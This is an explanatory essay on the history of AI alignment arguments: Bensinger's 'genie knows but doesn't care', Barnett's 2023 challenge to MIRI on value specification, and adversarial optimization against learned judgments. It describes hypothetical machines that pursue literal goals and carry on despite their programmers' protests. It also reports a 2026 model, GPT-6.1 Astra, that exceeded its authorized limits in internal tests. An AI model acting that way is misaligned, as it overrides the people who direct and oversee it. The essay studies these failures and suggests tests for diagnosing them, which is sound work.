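| Plan | Distance from the building | What the user would think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her where she is | 0 metres | Terrible |
| Have a firefighter carry her out | 30 metres | Very good |
| Have an explosion throw her out | 200 metres | Terrible |

If U(a) is the score that the machine gives to a plan a, it chooses

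a\* = the plan with the highest U(a).

Here U is the distance, so the machine chooses the explosion. The last column doesn't affect the choice, even if the machine can fill it in perfectly. To get a better choice, the user has to make U depend on that column.

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, made this argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering people who thought such dangerous misunderstandings could not happen, because a machine confused enough to mistake a drug drip for human happiness would be too confused to threaten anyone, while a clever one would know what people meant. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did. But its programmers would have to write its first goals before it was that clever, and their imperfect understanding would shape everything it did afterwards. Discovering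 the mistake would give the machine no reason to correct its goals.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Yudkowsky. On this account, a machine told to make people happy might put them all on a drip. It would listen to their protests and realise that its programmers now thought the goal was a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

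### Barnett's challenge

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most ordinary moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Some people took this as proof that MIRI had been wrong to think AI would not understand human values. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares replied that they had never held that view. They said the difficulty was getting a system to act on its understanding.

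Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, agreed with them about that but thought they still had something to concede. He distinguished three things that people often run together:

- a system understands what people value
- people have a function they can consult, which says how good or bad any outcome is
- a system tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

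A system might achieve the first without giving people the second, because it could lie about what it knew or refuse to answer. Barnett claimed that MIRI had once treated both the second and the third as hard problems, and that GPT-4 had made the second look much easier because people could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as good as an average person's. He predicted that people would soon be able to ask a later model the same questions about pictures and other inputs, and use its answers as an adequate measure of human values.

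He concluded that MIRI should now think alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is somewhat easier than it had thought. He warned at the start of the post that he was not saying MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

Barnett's evidence came mainly from MIRI's own publications. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Soares also marked two parts of the problem, getting the goal right and connecting the machine's choices to it. A year earlier, he had written that extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".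 Barnett thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that only the second part had ever seemed difficult.

He also read Bensinger's title differently from many of the people who repeated it. In his reading, the genie pursues the goal its programmers gave it far too exactly and doesn't care what they meant by it. If so, the essay was partly about how hard it is to specify a goal, the problem Barnett thought GPT-4 had made easier.

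Soares replied that he remembered people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they valued, and that the hard part was making it care. He had long said that most of the alignment problem was getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal at all. Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspected that this was part of the explanation. If AI could understand ordinary language only shortly before it became dangerous, that ability would come too late to help people specify its goals.

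A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and that readers had misunderstood him in a predictable way. Restating his point more simply, he said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had imagined that an AI given a precise goal would follow it to a literal and disastrous extreme. In his view, language models don't usually fail like that. They understand an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" and, more importantly, carry it out roughly as the user intended.

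### Whether good judgment survives a search for exceptions

The quotations support Barnett on the historical question, because MIRI's researchers treated specifying a goal as a serious difficulty, even if they thought getting a machine to pursue it was harder. That doesn't settle whether GPT-4's judgments are good enough to serve as a goal.

Barnett's standard was the judgment of an ordinary person, and he thought it unreasonable to demand more. But a system that searches for the plan with the highest score will not stick to ordinary cases, and it will find any plans that score highest by mistake. A model's moral judgments could be good in conversation and still fail when another system searches for whatever the model will approve, just as image classifiers failed on adversarial examples. Barnett mentions a related worry, which MIRI called edge instantiation, but most of his argument concerns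 how complicated human values are.

Bensinger's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that programmers write a goal in code and that the machine then maximises it. Nobody wrote GPT-4's goals that way, and the same training that taught it what people want also made it more likely to act accordingly. A system could still understand what people want and fail to act on it, but we can't infer that it will from an argument about a machine whose goal was fixed before it could understand anything.

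Barnett's best evidence is therefore that models usually follow instructions as people intend. Their good answers to moral questions are weaker evidence, because a model can answer correctly without acting on the answer, just as GPT-4o correctly defined a rhyme scheme but did not follow it when writing. Good conduct in ordinary conversations is better evidence, but it mostly shows how models behave in those conversations, and by 2026 developers were also giving them long tasks to carry out with little supervision.

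Late that September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This conduct is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will follow its instructions more faithfully.

It does not show whether the model understood its limits. The model may never have worked out that a particular action was off limits. It may have had the right rule but applied it to a wrong picture of the situation, as TaxiGPT did with its street map. Or it may have recognised the limit and gone ahead because something else, such as finishing the task, influenced it more. Only the last would be the failure Bensinger described.

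Testers could begin to find out whether a model broke a limit because it did not understand it by showing the model a record of its actions and asking whether each step was allowed. If the model could not tell, it probably had not understood the limit. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used that knowledge while it was working. To check, researchers would have to look for a representation of the limit in the model's internal activity during the task and see whether strengthening that representation changed the model's next action.

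OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing why it had exceeded its authority, since a model that does so is unsafe to release whatever the reason. But OpenAI would need to know the reason to fix the problem. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model that had misunderstood its limits, but they would do little for one that had understood them and exceeded them anyway.
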